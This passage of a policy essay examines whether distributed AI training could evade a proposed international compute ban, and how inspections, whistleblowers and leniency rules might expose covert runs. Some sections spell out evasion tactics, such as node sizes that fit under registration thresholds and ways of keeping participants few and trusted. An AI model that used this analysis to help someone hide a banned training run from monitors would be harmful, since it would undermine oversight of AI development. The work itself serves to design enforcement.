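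Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* presents the reassuring view. In 2025, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, two specialists in compute governance, argued that only about a dozen companies own enough computing power for a frontier model, even when all of each company's sites are counted together. A government could track those companies' chip purchases and ask cloud providers who rents large amounts of computing power. The article adds that even the smaller sites would be hard to keep secret, and that connecting them would require conspicuous construction to lay fiber-optic cable.

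Kryś and colleagues wrote in the same year that low-communication training was eroding monitors' ability to detect runs. But they agreed with Heim and Pilz that access to chips still matters, and expected export controls to remain useful. Rahman, writing a year later, is more worried and calls the enforcement gap "actively growing". Ansari thinks that within a decade, monitors could lose the ability to physically detect frontier runs if distributed training keeps scaling up.

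The argument about cables is much weaker now that Covenant-72B has been trained over ordinary internet connections. The argument about ownership depends on the size of the training run. Few organizations could buy 75,000 chips, and those that could would have trouble hiding it, so Heim and Pilz are probably right about a ban at 10^26 FLOP or above. At 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP, any company with a few million or a few tens of millions of dollars to spend could violate the ban, and no government could watch them all as closely as it could watch a dozen technology giants. Transformer also cautions that a shift toward reinforcement learning could weaken the reassuring view.

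### The 1,280-gigabyte memory limit

The original MIRI draft measured clusters only by their speed. But some chips have much more memory than others of similar speed. Fifty of Nvidia's older A100 chips are slightly slower than 16 H100s but have 4,000 gigabytes of memory instead of 1,280. Under that draft, an owner could keep them unregistered and use them to train a much larger model. In April 2026, MIRI therefore added a second criterion, which also requires a cluster to be registered if its AI chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total.

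Under this limit, an unregistered node can have only 16 of those A100s, and the largest model it can hold shrinks from about 240 billion parameters to 91 billion. An evader then has to overtrain the smaller model or split a larger one between nodes. Rahman estimates that either approach takes about five times as many nodes to reach the same quality.

The cost rises much less than the number of nodes, probably because each node is smaller. Five times as many A100 nodes, each with about a third of the chips, would cost roughly 60 percent more. Rahman's paper estimates an increase of about 50 percent for a run of 10^25 FLOP, while MIRI's earlier announcement says the limit "nearly doubles" the cost of training frontier-scale models. Neither explains the difference. The announcement may refer to a larger run. Rahman also raised the simulator's initial compression assumption from 16-fold to 150-fold,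 which may have changed the result.

Neither figure applies to the cheapest way of breaking MIRI's own ban. Each node in the two-node run has 16 H100s with exactly 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, so the new limit does not affect it. The same is true of the 4,706-node run. Even at 10^25 FLOP, the effect depends on connection speed. At 1 Gbit/s, Rahman's cheapest run already uses nodes of 16 H100s, and its model is only slightly worse than the one from the 34-node run.

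The memory limit is still worth having, because it closes an obvious loophole and puts little burden on anyone else. A standard eight-chip H100-generation server has only half the memory the limit allows. Scher and colleagues mention that the registration threshold might have to fall to 8 H100-equivalents. If the memory limit fell with it, the smallest run would need at least four nodes instead of two, but many more ordinary owners would be close to having to register.

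### Rahman's ratings of the countermeasures

Rahman rates six countermeasures separately for private evaders and for states, along with the burden on everyone else.

| Countermeasure | Against non-state evaders | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth caps | High | Low | Extreme |
| Internet traffic monitoring | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
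| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |

Rahman recommends the last four and rejects bandwidth caps, which would also have to slow household internet connections. No measure gets a high rating against a state, which could keep a secret project out of the national registry and refuse to let inspectors in. The high rating for a chip registry against private evaders seems generous for now, because it assumes location checks that many existing chips cannot perform.

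### Inspections

A challenge inspection is a visit at short notice to a site that another party suspects. According to Rahman, the United States and Russia set a precedent by inspecting each other's nuclear facilities 18 times a year from 2011 to 2022. At that rate, inspectors could make about 36 visits during a two-year training run. They could not search ordinary buildings at random, so they would need sales records, intelligence or an informant to decide where to go. This is one reason Baker and colleagues consider inspections for hidden clusters a supplement to other methods.

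Inspectors would also have a harder time interpreting what they find. A large data center is easy to recognize on entry, and if it is undeclared, the violation is clear. At a small node, inspectors would find two or three servers and would have to prove that these were working with others elsewhere.

The servers may provide that proof, since a node in basic DiLoCo holds the whole model. If inspectors can read the model, they may be able to show that it has had far more training than 16 chips could have provided. MIRI hopes such visits will turn up evidence linking one node to the rest of the network, and Rahman argues that a single discovery could expose the whole operation. The MIRI draft would give inspectors access to records of chip transfers, which might lead them from one node to the supplier of the others.

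### Stopping a run that survives the loss of nodes

A run can continue without a node even after inspectors have found it and proved what it was doing. INTELLECT-1 usually kept going when a node dropped out, and Decoupled DiLoCo was designed to do so. Closing one of 34 nodes would slow the run by about 3 percent. If inspectors closed half of them midway through a two-year run, the rest would need about one extra year to finish. Rahman therefore recommends coordinating inspections of the suspected sites instead of inspecting them one by one. A single raid would also warn the operators of the other nodes.

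Copies of the model would also be harder to find than in a conventional run, which keeps most of them in one place. An evader could resume training from any surviving copy on new hardware, or stop early and use the model as it is. The authorities would have to find every copy to undo the violation completely.

Scher and colleagues want chips kept in a few declared facilities, partly so that other states can disable them if a country breaks the agreement. Article XII of their draft allows cyberattacks, seizures and military strikes as a last resort, and they expect attackers could shut down a data center without much collateral damage. That expectation does not hold for dozens of nodes in ordinary buildings, some of which may be in countries that have done nothing wrong.

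A gentler alternative would be chips built to need a new digital license from time to time. In one design that Ansari describes, a chip would fall to 1 percent of its normal speed when its license expired. The authorities could then stop every licensed chip in a run without knowing where it was. But Ansari cites estimates that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop such hardware, and that the hardware would take another four years to spread widely enough. Many governments would also refuse to let foreign powers switch off their chips.

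Kryś and colleagues worry most about networks whose nodes coordinate among themselves, because there would be no central operator whom a government could order to stop. No training run has worked entirely this way yet. Even Covenant-72B depended on one company and a commercial storage service, and a court order to either would probably have interrupted it. A single owner with many sites is also a clear target once the authorities identify it.

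*Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, a 2024 position paper, argues instead that decentralized training would reduce the risks from frontier models. It considers a network of independently owned nodes that each hold only part of the model. Such a network might be easier to stop than one using DiLoCo, because training cannot continue if every node with a particular part disconnects. A large enough group of owners could therefore end the run without help from inspectors.

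## Who would be inside a scattered run and what they could report

Having many participants makes a run easier to expose only if enough of them know what it is and can back up what they say. Rahman, in discussing informants, instead treats every added node as an added risk of exposure. The organizer of a banned run could give inspectors everything they need, while a landlord may have only a tenant's electricity bills to offer.

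### What each person would know

There has never been an illegal run of this kind, so the entries below are inferences from how the public runs worked.

| Role | Would probably know | Could show an inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Organizer | Purpose, size and sites of the whole run | Plans, accounts, list of nodes, the model |
| Training engineer | Purpose and size, perhaps not the addresses | Code, logs, the model |
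| Compute owner who joined knowingly | Purpose of the run and their own part in it | Agreement, payments, software, often the model |
| Installer or technician | Hardware and addresses of the sites they visit | Photographs, serial numbers, work orders |
| Chip supplier | What a customer ordered and where it went | Invoices, shipping records |
| Landlord | Who rents the space and how much power they use | Lease, electricity bills |

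The core team can be small. The technical reports list 12 authors for INTELLECT-1, 9 for Covenant-72B and 12 for Pluralis-8B, a 2026 run by Pluralis Research. Author lists are only a rough guide to staffing, but they suggest that about a dozen people can organize a run.

People with the right skills are also fairly easy to identify in advance. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier AI. A treaty body could interview many of them, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview staff at the facilities they visit. Baker and colleagues point out that employees may reveal a violation in an interview without meaning to. However, Prime Intellect and Pluralis have published their training software, so an evader who uses a known method may not need anyone prominent enough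 to be on the interview list.

Technicians know much less. Someone who sets up two servers in a back room sees 16 H100s, which the MIRI draft lets anyone own without registering. Reporting them wouldn't prove a violation, but it would give inspectors an address. A technician who looks after ten such rooms for the same customer could report much stronger evidence, because the draft forbids owners from splitting a cluster to avoid registration.

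The number of technicians would grow more slowly than the number of nodes, since one person can look after many sites. Rahman cites Meta's training of Llama 3.1-405B, in which 16,384 H100s had 419 hardware failures in 54 days, about one per 50,000 hours of chip use. At that rate, the 544 chips in the simulated 34-node run would fail about 190 times in two years, a little less than twice a week. Two or three technicians could handle that if the sites were reasonably close together.

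The 4,706-node run would have about 36 failures a day, enough work for several dozen technicians. Installing the hardware within six months would take 26 crews, if each finished one site a day. That is a lot of people to keep quiet, but probably closer to a hundred than to several thousand. The number of landlords and neighbors does rise with every site, but they would know the least.

### The traces left by public runs

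Prime Intellect publicized INTELLECT-1 widely. A public dashboard tracked the training in real time, and the report by Jaghouar and colleagues includes a map of the nodes. It also credits 26 contributors. A few are well-known organizations, such as Hugging Face, but most appear under pseudonyms.

A covert organizer would leave all of this out, but other traces were essential to how the system worked. Every node sent a signal to a central store every two seconds, and the system dropped any node that sent none for six seconds. All the nodes were on one private network, run through the commercial service Tailscale. A new node had to download the complete model before it could start, so Prime Intellect had every node keep the latest copy ready to share. Any of the 30 providers could therefore have handed over the whole model as evidence.

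Covenant-72B left a more permanent record. According to Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One*, a progress report from early in the run, newcomers joined by creating an online storage folder and posting its location and read key to the blockchain. Lidin and colleagues confirm that every participant could see where the others stored their updates. An observer who saved one copy of the model and the updates selected in each later round could reconstruct the training from that point on. Cloudflare hosted all the folders and presumably has account details for their owners.

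Even so, the record doesn't give an exact figure for the compute. Contributors sent in only their updates and could speed up their own machines, so Covenant AI had to estimate the number of tokens from the number of contributors, their expected batch size and the length of each round. An investigator would also have to rely on an estimate, which could matter in court if a run was close to the legal limit.

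Pluralis-8B is the best example of a run on ordinary people's hardware. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how 330 contributor nodes, most of them with consumer graphics cards, helped train a model with 8.6 billion parameters over 40 days in May and June. Nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times. Contributors had to log in, and the company kept a database of their accounts, their machines and the part of the model each machine worked on. A separate program regularly recorded which nodes were present.

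The operator, Pluralis, also did much of the computing itself. At one point in the run, the public dashboard showed it supplying 92 percent of the computing power and outside contributors 8 percent. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run was not fully decentralized, because it could not work without certain Pluralis machines. Pluralis would therefore have been an obvious company for an investigator to question.

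A banned run could operate without maps and dashboards, but its nodes would still have to find one another and exchange updates. Someone would also have to decide which machines to trust, and would probably have a list of the nodes.

### Inspectors who join

Anyone who can join a run can also inspect it. Covenant AI required no approval to join, so an inspector with one suitable server could have obtained the complete model, the locations of other participants' updates, and time-stamped records of who contributed. Joining Pluralis-8B would have been even cheaper, since it took a suitable graphics card, an account and a good internet connection.

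The blockchain identifies participants only by number, so an inspector would not get a list of names. Investigators would have to trace participants through storage accounts, payments or internet addresses, which may be impossible if the companies holding those records are in uncooperative countries.

Pluralis-8B's machines found one another through a shared directory, with separate listings for each part of the model. The company's monitoring program joined the network through the ordinary admission process and read these listings. An inspector's machine could probably have learned something similar, at least about machines working on the same part of the model as it was. But the entries expire soon after a machine leaves, so the inspector would have to be on the network during the run, whereas blockchain records can be examined years later.

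Inspectors might also be able to sabotage an open run. Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, suggests that outsiders could repeatedly join a dangerous run and submit bad updates until it failed. Long expects this to be expensive, and to stop working if the network checks contributions well enough. Covenant-72B's validator already scored contributors and limited the influence of any single update, so sabotage by a few machines would probably have achieved little.

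An organizer can keep inspectors out by admitting only trusted owners, but must first find those owners. Scher proposes sting operations, in which undercover officers look for chip owners willing to rent or sell to covert projects, and for researchers willing to work on them. Officers could also pose as chip owners. Approaching any stranger would then carry some risk, so the organizer would do best to recruit only people they already know, which rules out crowds like those Folding@home attracted.

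### Whether openness makes a run safer

Long, who works at Pluralis, argues that open networks should reduce the overall risk from frontier AI. Companies keep their training data and methods secret, so users cannot tell whether someone has planted harmful behavior in a model. In an open network, the design, the data and any later changes are public. Participants also govern the model together, so no single owner can remove its safeguards. And smaller countries can own a share of a powerful model instead of depending on one built elsewhere, which should weaken the race between companies and between states.

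There is a reasonable case for preferring open networks to secretive companies, at least for finding hidden flaws. Outsiders can download Covenant-72B, including versions from different stages of training, and examine it themselves.

Very little of the argument applies to a covert run. Its organizers would have to hide the design, data and membership from the authorities, and therefore from the public. Shared governance would offer little protection, because everyone with a vote would already have chosen to take part in a banned run. The feature most likely to remain is that nobody can switch the model off alone, which Long considers the greatest long-term danger.

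Openness makes a run easy for a treaty body to find, but not easy to stop. According to Long, participants who earn money from a successful model will be reluctant to withdraw, and some may live where the ban does not apply.

### When no participant has the whole model

No contributor to Pluralis-8B could have handed over the complete model, because Pluralis split its layers into seven stages and each contributor's machine held only one. Separate machines passed data between the stages. These stored information about how the whole system fitted together, but none of the weights. Outside contributors could work only on the five middle stages, so even all of them together could not have assembled a working copy.

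An insider might try to collect the stages one at a time by leaving and rejoining. Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, propose a way to prevent this. Suppose one stage ends with a matrix of weights V and the next begins with a matrix U. The two stages agree on a random invertible matrix T, replace V with VT, and replace U with T⁻¹U. The model as a whole behaves exactly as before, because

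VT × T⁻¹U = VU

The stages then discard T and later repeat the process with a new one, so a stage copied today will not work with a neighboring stage copied next week. In tests with small models, repairing such a mismatch took at least 60 percent as much training text as training from scratch.

Long and colleagues designed this to protect the commercial value of a shared model, but it would also limit what an informant could prove. Inspectors could not run the model to see how capable it was unless they seized one node from every stage at the same moment, because stages from the same moment still fit together. To do that, they would need to know where at least one node of each stage was.

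But a treaty that limits compute doesn't require proof of capability, and a contributor who holds a single stage can estimate the compute used by the whole run. Each training step in Pluralis-8B covered 2,048 samples of 4,096 tokens, or 8.4 million tokens, and every worker tracked the step number. After about 60,000 steps, a contributor could calculate that the model had seen 500 billion tokens. An average stage has around 1.2 billion parameters, so at six operations per parameter per token, one stage used about 3.7 × 10^21 FLOP. Multiplying by seven gives 2.6 × 10^22 for the whole model, not far below the 3.1 × 10^22 that Pluralis measured.

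The same calculation would work for a larger run. If a banned run of 10^24 FLOP had seven equal stages, each would account for about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP. A participant who knew about only one stage could still show that the run had passed 10^22 FLOP, the point at which the MIRI draft requires approval. This evidence would come from logs, which are much easier to fake than a working model, so inspectors would want to see the same figures from several participants.

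In the cheapest runs in Rahman's simulation, at 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, every node holds a complete copy of the model. In the 4,706-node run, each node holds half. MIRI's memory limit may push some evaders to split the model. Rahman expects the limit to help informants because it forces evaders to use more nodes, but people at those nodes might have less evidence to show.

Someone who holds a copy of the model may not be able to hand it over. A compute owner in a volunteer run controls the server and can usually copy what is on it, while a technician employed by a single company may be able to enter the server room but not log in to the machine.

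### Owners who do not know

The owner of the chips may not be a participant in the run. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* explains that the company's runs combine graphics cards in people's homes with machines from large cloud companies and from small operators on rental marketplaces. When a machine is rented, the customer is the one who joins the run, and the owner may know only that someone is paying for the machine.

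If an evader splits a run among several cloud companies, the run might involve half a dozen compute owners, none of them a potential informant. Kryś and colleagues think that if the companies compare records, the amount of data a group of chips exchanges and the internet addresses it communicates with might reveal such a run.

Unwitting owners could be good witnesses. They have customer names, payment details and network records, and they have no loyalty to the organizer. They also have less to fear from the authorities than a knowing participant does. But they would have no reason to come forward until somebody asked them, so investigators would need another source first. A treaty could change this by requiring owners to find out what their larger customers are doing, which would make some owners potential informants.

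### Four ways to organize the same run

The number of informed people depends much more on who owns the nodes than on how many nodes there are. The table compares four arrangements. The middle two use Rahman's 34-node run as the example, and their figures are rough estimates based on a core team of about a dozen.

| Arrangement | People who would know | Evidence they could provide | Reach of outside law |
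|---|---|---|---|
| Open volunteer network | Every contributor and anyone watching | Updates, records of participants, often the model | Good for the operator, poor for anonymous members abroad |
| Closed group of independent owners | About 45 | Agreements, payments, usually the model | Good in countries that enforce the treaty |
| One company with many sites | About 12, plus a few technicians who know part of it | Everything from the core team, addresses from technicians | Good in countries that enforce the treaty |
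| State program | Possibly many, all vetted | Much the same as in a company, but secret by law | Very poor |

An open network is the easiest to expose because an inspector needs no informant. It can really only evade the ban if its operator and most of its contributors are beyond the reach of the countries enforcing it.

The exposure argument applies best to a closed group of owners. Since each of the 34 owners would be paying for a node, all of them would have to know roughly what they had joined. Most could produce a complete model to prove it. They would also be independent of the organizer, who could not dismiss them or easily take back what they had.

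One company could run the same 34 nodes with about a third as many informed people, all of whom it had chosen and was paying. Rahman simulates this arrangement, but it is the weakest case for Rahman's argument about informants. Any of the company's engineers could still provide conclusive evidence, but the same is true of a company with all its chips in one building. Scattering the hardware mainly adds technicians, suppliers and landlords, who can give inspectors addresses. That might be enough if inspectors follow them up quickly and find the model on a server.

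In a state program, the number of informed people may matter little. Rahman rates whistleblower programs as weak against states because one country's program cannot easily reach people inside another's secret project. Scher and colleagues add that foreign intelligence services may be unable to see what happens inside military facilities. The proposed remedies therefore aim to get people or messages out. The MIRI draft offers asylum, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends it along with reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance and interviews in neutral places with guarantees of safety. The paper estimates that whistleblower programs could be ready within a year, but a government running a secret project is unlikely to send its engineers to be interviewed.

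Other states' spies may be a more realistic source. According to Baker and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies. Inspectors would then need access to the site. Scher notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows short-notice inspections of any site in a member state, with no right of refusal, but no member has ever requested one. A state also has little reason to scatter a run this small. It could put all 544 chips in one guarded room, where satellites would probably miss them and very few people would need to know about them.

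## How the number of participants changes the chance of exposure

A large group is more likely to leak a secret than a small one if each member's chance of reporting it doesn't depend on the size of the group. But people in large groups can leave the reporting to somebody else, and then extra participants add little to the chance of exposure. A treaty can counter this by sparing the first participant who reports from punishment, which gives everyone a reason to come forward before the others do.

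### The exposure formula

A short formula shows how much difference extra informants could make if, as Rahman expects, their number grows with the number of nodes. Suppose that N people know about a run, that each has the same yearly chance p of exposing it, and that they decide independently. Each person stays silent for a year with probability 1 − p. The chance that all of them stay silent for T years is that number multiplied by itself NT times, so the chance of exposure is

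1 − (1 − p)^(NT)

The table applies this to a two-year run, about the length Rahman assumes. A company with many sites might have 12 informed people, its core team, while a closed group of 34 owners would have about 45. The 4,706-node run might involve about 100 people if one company owned all the nodes, and about 5,000 if every node had a different owner.

| Informed people | p = 4 in a million | p = 0.1% | p = 1% |
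|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.01% | 2.4% | 21% |
| 45 | 0.04% | 8.6% | 60% |
| 100 | 0.08% | 18% | 87% |
| 5,000 | 3.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

At a reporting rate of 0.1 percent, the 4,706-node run would probably stay secret with one owner but would almost certainly be exposed with thousands. At a rate of 4 in a million, it would probably stay secret even if 5,000 people knew about it.

When the chance of exposure is small, it is roughly N × T × p, so doubling the reporting rate p has the same effect as doubling the number of people N. The reporting rate is much harder to estimate. An organizer who accepted a 5 percent risk over two years could let about 6,400 people know if the yearly rate per person were 4 in a million, but only 25 if it were 0.1 percent and two if it were 1 percent.

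The formula also helps compare a long run with a faster one that needs more sites. If every node has its own owner, training twice as fast requires at least twice as many owners to keep the secret for half as long, so the risk of exposure stays the same or rises slightly. A company with a fixed core team lowers its risk by training faster, because the same dozen people have to keep quiet for only half the time.

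Exposure may come too late even when it is likely. With 45 people and a rate of 1 percent, there is a 50 percent chance that nobody has reported after 18 months, when the run would be three-quarters complete. *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen 2022) cites the philosopher David Coady's point that many conspiracies need secrecy only until they have achieved their purpose. A treaty evader needs secrecy only until a usable model exists and copies of it are out of reach.

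### Estimating the reporting rate from past scandals

The rate of 4 in a million comes from *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016). Grimes wanted to show that conspiracies as large as a faked moon landing could not stay secret for long, and estimated p from three real scandals:

| Scandal | People counted | Years until exposure | Yearly p per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
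| Tuskegee, where US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| Misleading forensic evidence from the FBI laboratory | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Grimes assumed that each secret had at least a 50 percent chance of coming out by the time it did, and worked backward to the lowest p consistent with this. The calculation is easy to reproduce, but the result depends heavily on the number of people counted. Grimes counted the agency's entire staff for PRISM, and the present-day officer corps of the whole US Public Health Service for Tuskegee. Grimes chose such high numbers to get an extreme lower bound for p.

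Counting fewer people as knowing the secret gives much higher rates. If only one in a hundred agency employees knew about PRISM, p would be about 0.04 percent. The FBI's misleading testimony came largely from a group of 28 hair analysts, and counting only them would put p at 0.4 percent. Rates of 0.1 to 1 percent are therefore plausible for people who know a secret, though nobody has measured them.

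Hagen points out a bias in the other direction, since Grimes used only conspiracies that came to light and nobody can count the ones that did not. If nine similar secrets stayed hidden for every one exposed, the true rate would be several times lower than these cases suggest. So 4 in a million is not a strict lower bound, although it is probably too low for a small group of fully informed people. Hagen also objects that the three cases are too different to yield a common rate. On the journal's website, another critic noted that one of the three estimates is more than 50 times the other two.

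The mathematics was also flawed. Grimes's published curves for groups that shrink as their members die showed the chance of exposure eventually falling. A reader explained in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016) that this is impossible, because a secret that has come out cannot become secret again. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed the equations for groups of changing size. The error did not affect the results for groups of constant size, including the three estimates of p.

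The corrected approach adds up the risk over time, which is useful for runs that people join and leave. Someone who leaves a banned run still knows about it. If 45 people are active at any time and 15 of them are replaced each year, two years produce 120 person-years of knowledge, compared with 90 if nobody is replaced. At a 1 percent chance of exposure per person-year, that raises the total chance of exposure from 60 to 70 percent.

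Even after the correction, Grimes's formula treats the yearly chance of at least one leak as if it were the average number of leaks per year, so the chance of exposure it calculates for two years can never exceed 86 percent, however many people know. For a faked moon landing with 411,000 conspirators, it gives 3.7 years to reach a 95 percent chance of exposure, while the simpler formula above gives 1.8. The two formulas agree closely when N × p is small, which covers most cases of interest here. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) uses the same low rate without a new estimate.

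The three scandals also have limited relevance to self-reporting. The philosopher M Dentith objects that none of the people who exposed the scandals had taken part in the wrongdoing. Hagen replies that they did at least work for the institutions involved. In a banned run, their closest counterparts would be technicians or uninvolved colleagues, not compute owners reporting their own wrongdoing.

People can also report a secret without exposing it. The Tuskegee researchers had published their work in medical journals, and the FBI's Frederic Whitehurst wrote several hundred letters to superiors before the problems became public. If only one report in ten leads inspectors to the run, a reporting rate of 1 percent has the same effect as a rate of 0.1 percent when every report does. For 100 people over two years, the chance of exposure then falls from 87 to 18 percent. A treaty body could raise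 that chance by having staff who read reports and can order inspections.

Small runs are likely to stay secret under almost any assumption. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (Ross 2022) notes that arguments of this kind cannot rule out small conspiracies that never need new members. If five people ran the two-node version of a banned run for two years, the chance of exposure would be about 10 percent at a rate of 1 percent per person per year, and about 1 percent at a rate of 0.1 percent.

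### Shared loyalty and shared fear

The formula assumes that people decide independently whether to talk, but participants in a banned run would often have the same reasons to talk or stay silent. They may be old friends, believe in the same cause, or fear the same employer. An organizer would choose them partly on this basis.

Suppose that half of all groups are completely loyal and that members of the other half each have a 2 percent yearly chance of reporting. The average rate is 1 percent, as in the last column of the table. But for a group of 100 over two years, the chance of exposure is only 49 percent, compared with 87 percent from the simple formula. With 5,000 people it is still 50 percent, because adding members to a loyal group doesn't raise its chance of exposure. Whenever the reporting rate varies between groups, the simple formula overestimates the average chance of exposure.

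Shared feelings can also break up a group. An arrest, an unpaid bill or a rumor about an informant might make everyone more willing to report at the same time. After months with no possible informants, an organizer would then face many in the same week. The average reporting rate is little help in predicting when this might happen.

### Waiting for somebody else to report

Even people who want the run to stop may stay silent if they think somebody else will report it. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) describes this problem as a game. Everyone in a group of N people gains b if at least one of them acts, but whoever acts loses c, which is smaller than b. Each person would act if nobody else did, but would prefer that someone else did.

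In the symmetric equilibrium, everyone stays silent with the same probability s, and nobody can do better by changing it. A person who reports gets b − c for certain. A person who stays silent gets b unless all the others are silent too, which happens with probability s^(N−1). The two options must be equally good:

b − c = b × (1 − s^(N−1))

This gives s = (c/b)^(1/(N−1)). The chance that all N people stay silent is s^N, or

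(c/b)^(N/(N−1))

This rises as N increases. *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma* (Guha, 2020) derives the same result with the benefit set to 1. The table shows the results when the cost of reporting is half its benefit to each person.

| People | Each person's chance of reporting | Chance that nobody reports |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 12 | 6.1% | 47% |
| 45 | 1.6% | 49% |
| 5,000 | 0.014% | 50% |

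These chances apply to the whole episode, not to a single year. They seriously challenge Rahman's argument because p, each person's chance of reporting, is no longer fixed. It falls almost in proportion as the group grows, which cancels out the effect of having more potential informants. The first few additions cause most of the drop in the chance that anyone reports. Beyond about a dozen people, adding more barely lowers that chance.

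In this equilibrium, the chance that nobody reports is at most c/b, a person's loss from reporting divided by the benefit of a report. If c is a tenth of b, somebody reports at least 90 percent of the time, whatever the size of the group. Reducing c through safe channels and protection from reprisals therefore helps more than adding participants does. A personal reward larger than c removes the dilemma, since each person then gains by reporting whatever the others do.

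Experiments support only part of the theory. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) found in *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma* that people volunteer less often in larger groups, as predicted. But Guha reports that in this and other experiments, large groups were less likely than medium-sized ones to have no volunteer. In one study from the 1990s, every group with more than nine members had at least one volunteer.

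Guha's explanation is that some people always prepare for the worst case, in which nobody else acts. Estimates of their share range from about 5 percent in a large German sample to more than half in one experiment. Even at 5 percent, a random group of 45 would have a 90 percent chance of including at least one such person, and a group of 12 would have a 46 percent chance.

That is encouraging for a treaty, but an organizer would not pick participants at random. Also, laboratory volunteers risk only a little money, whereas an informant may lose a career or go to prison. Finally, in the game, everyone benefits from a report. This may be true of a technician who dislikes the project, but a compute owner who joined willingly probably wants it to succeed. For such owners, b may be zero or negative, in which case the public benefit gives them no reason to report.

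Timing makes the problem worse. *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Weesie, 1994) analyzes a version of the game in which people can see whether anyone has acted yet. They choose how long to wait, hoping that somebody else will go first, while the delay makes everyone worse off. In a banned run, training would continue while potential informants waited.

### How leniency turns waiting into a race

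Leniency for the first reporter makes waiting dangerous. Its effect on a compute owner depends on seven quantities:

- V is what the owner expects to gain if the run stays secret;
- F is the full penalty if it does not, including any confiscated hardware;
- r is the penalty the owner would still face after reporting first;
- R is any reward for reporting;
- k covers other costs of reporting, such as legal fees and retaliation;
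- d is the chance that monitors find the run without a participant's help;
- q is the chance that another participant reports it.

The total chance of exposure for an owner who stays silent is x = 1 − (1 − d)(1 − q). If money is all that matters and the owner's report would arrive first, reporting is the better choice when

R − r − k > (1 − x)V − xF

The left side is the result of reporting, and the right side is the expected result of staying silent. Solving for x gives the level of risk at which the owner should report:

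x > (V + k + r − R) / (V + F)

Suppose an owner who has put a $900,000 node into the 34-node run hopes to gain $300,000, would lose $2 million in hardware and fines if caught, and would spend $100,000 on reporting. These amounts are invented for illustration. Without leniency, r equals F, so the threshold is above 100 percent and the owner never reports. If the first reporter pays half the penalty, the threshold is 61 percent. With a full exemption, it falls to 17 percent.

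Suppose that monitors have a 5 percent chance of finding the run without a report. The owner should then report if there is at least a 13 percent chance that one of the others will. In a partnership of two, the owner would have to distrust the other partner a good deal to reach that threshold. With 33 other owners, a 0.4 percent chance of each one reporting is enough. Under leniency, a large group is therefore much easier to destabilize than a small one, the opposite of what the volunteer's dilemma predicts.

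The race may never start, though. If all 34 owners trust one another completely, each faces only the 5 percent risk from monitors. That is below the 17 percent threshold, so no owner gains by reporting. A treaty body could change this by raising the chance of detection above 17 percent, which would be difficult with small nodes, or by adding a reward of $300,000, which would lower the threshold to about 4 percent. Each owner would then do better by reporting, even if nobody else ever would.

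Economists have studied these choices mainly for cartels, in which companies secretly agree on prices. In *Divide et Impera* (2004), Giancarlo Spagnolo argues that leniency deters cartels by undermining trust between their members. A company that reports the cartel escapes its own fine, so each company has to consider before joining that another might report it. The strongest leniency program Spagnolo describes also pays the first company to report, using the fines on the others.

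The source of the reward money matters because a group might otherwise arrange for one member to report and share the reward. The group would lose money by doing this if the reward were always smaller than the fines the others paid. In the 34-node example, fines and confiscations of $2 million per owner would total $66 million for the 33 who did not report, so a reward of several million would still leave the group far worse off.

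Massimo Motta and Michele Polo point out in *Leniency Programs and Cartel Prosecution* (2003) that leniency also makes joining a cartel less risky, because members have a chance of escaping punishment. They still find leniency useful for an authority with limited resources, and recommend offering it even after an investigation has begun.

This drawback would be small for a run with many owners. Someone who joins a group of 34 and expects every member to try to report first has only about a 3 percent chance of succeeding, so the expected penalty hardly changes, whereas in a group of two it falls by half. Leniency therefore weakens deterrence less in the runs where participants have the most reason to distrust one another.

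Motta and Polo's advice about open investigations also applies to scattered hardware. When inspectors find one node, the owners of the others face a much higher risk of exposure. If the exemption is still available for information about the remaining sites, some owners may call the authorities before trying to hide their servers, but if the first raid ends the offer, they have a strong reason to hide them.

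### Leniency for more than one reporter

A prize that only one person can win is worth less to each competitor as the number of competitors grows. If all 34 owners in the example report at once, each has a 1 in 34 chance of saving $2 million, which is worth about $59,000. That is less than the $100,000 cost of reporting. An owner who expects many others to report might therefore not do so, and the race to be first would prompt fewer reports.

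In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Ordered Leniency* (2020), Claudia Landeo and Kathryn Spier propose reducing the penalties of group members who report, based on the order in which they come forward. The first gets the largest reduction, and later ones get smaller reductions. Owners still have a reason to report early, but an owner who might come third has a reason to report too.

In the example, the authority might cut the penalties of the first five reporters by 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20 percent. An owner equally likely to report in any position could then expect to save about $176,000, well above the cost of reporting. The authority would give up $6 million of a possible $68 million in penalties, instead of $2 million.

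Whether the extra reports are worth this depends on how the run distributes the model. In a run like Covenant-72B, one participant can give inspectors the whole model, so a fifth report would add little. In a run that splits the model among participants, as Pluralis-8B did, inspectors would want several people to confirm the same figures, so ordered leniency makes more sense.

### Why compute owners are harder to reach than cartels

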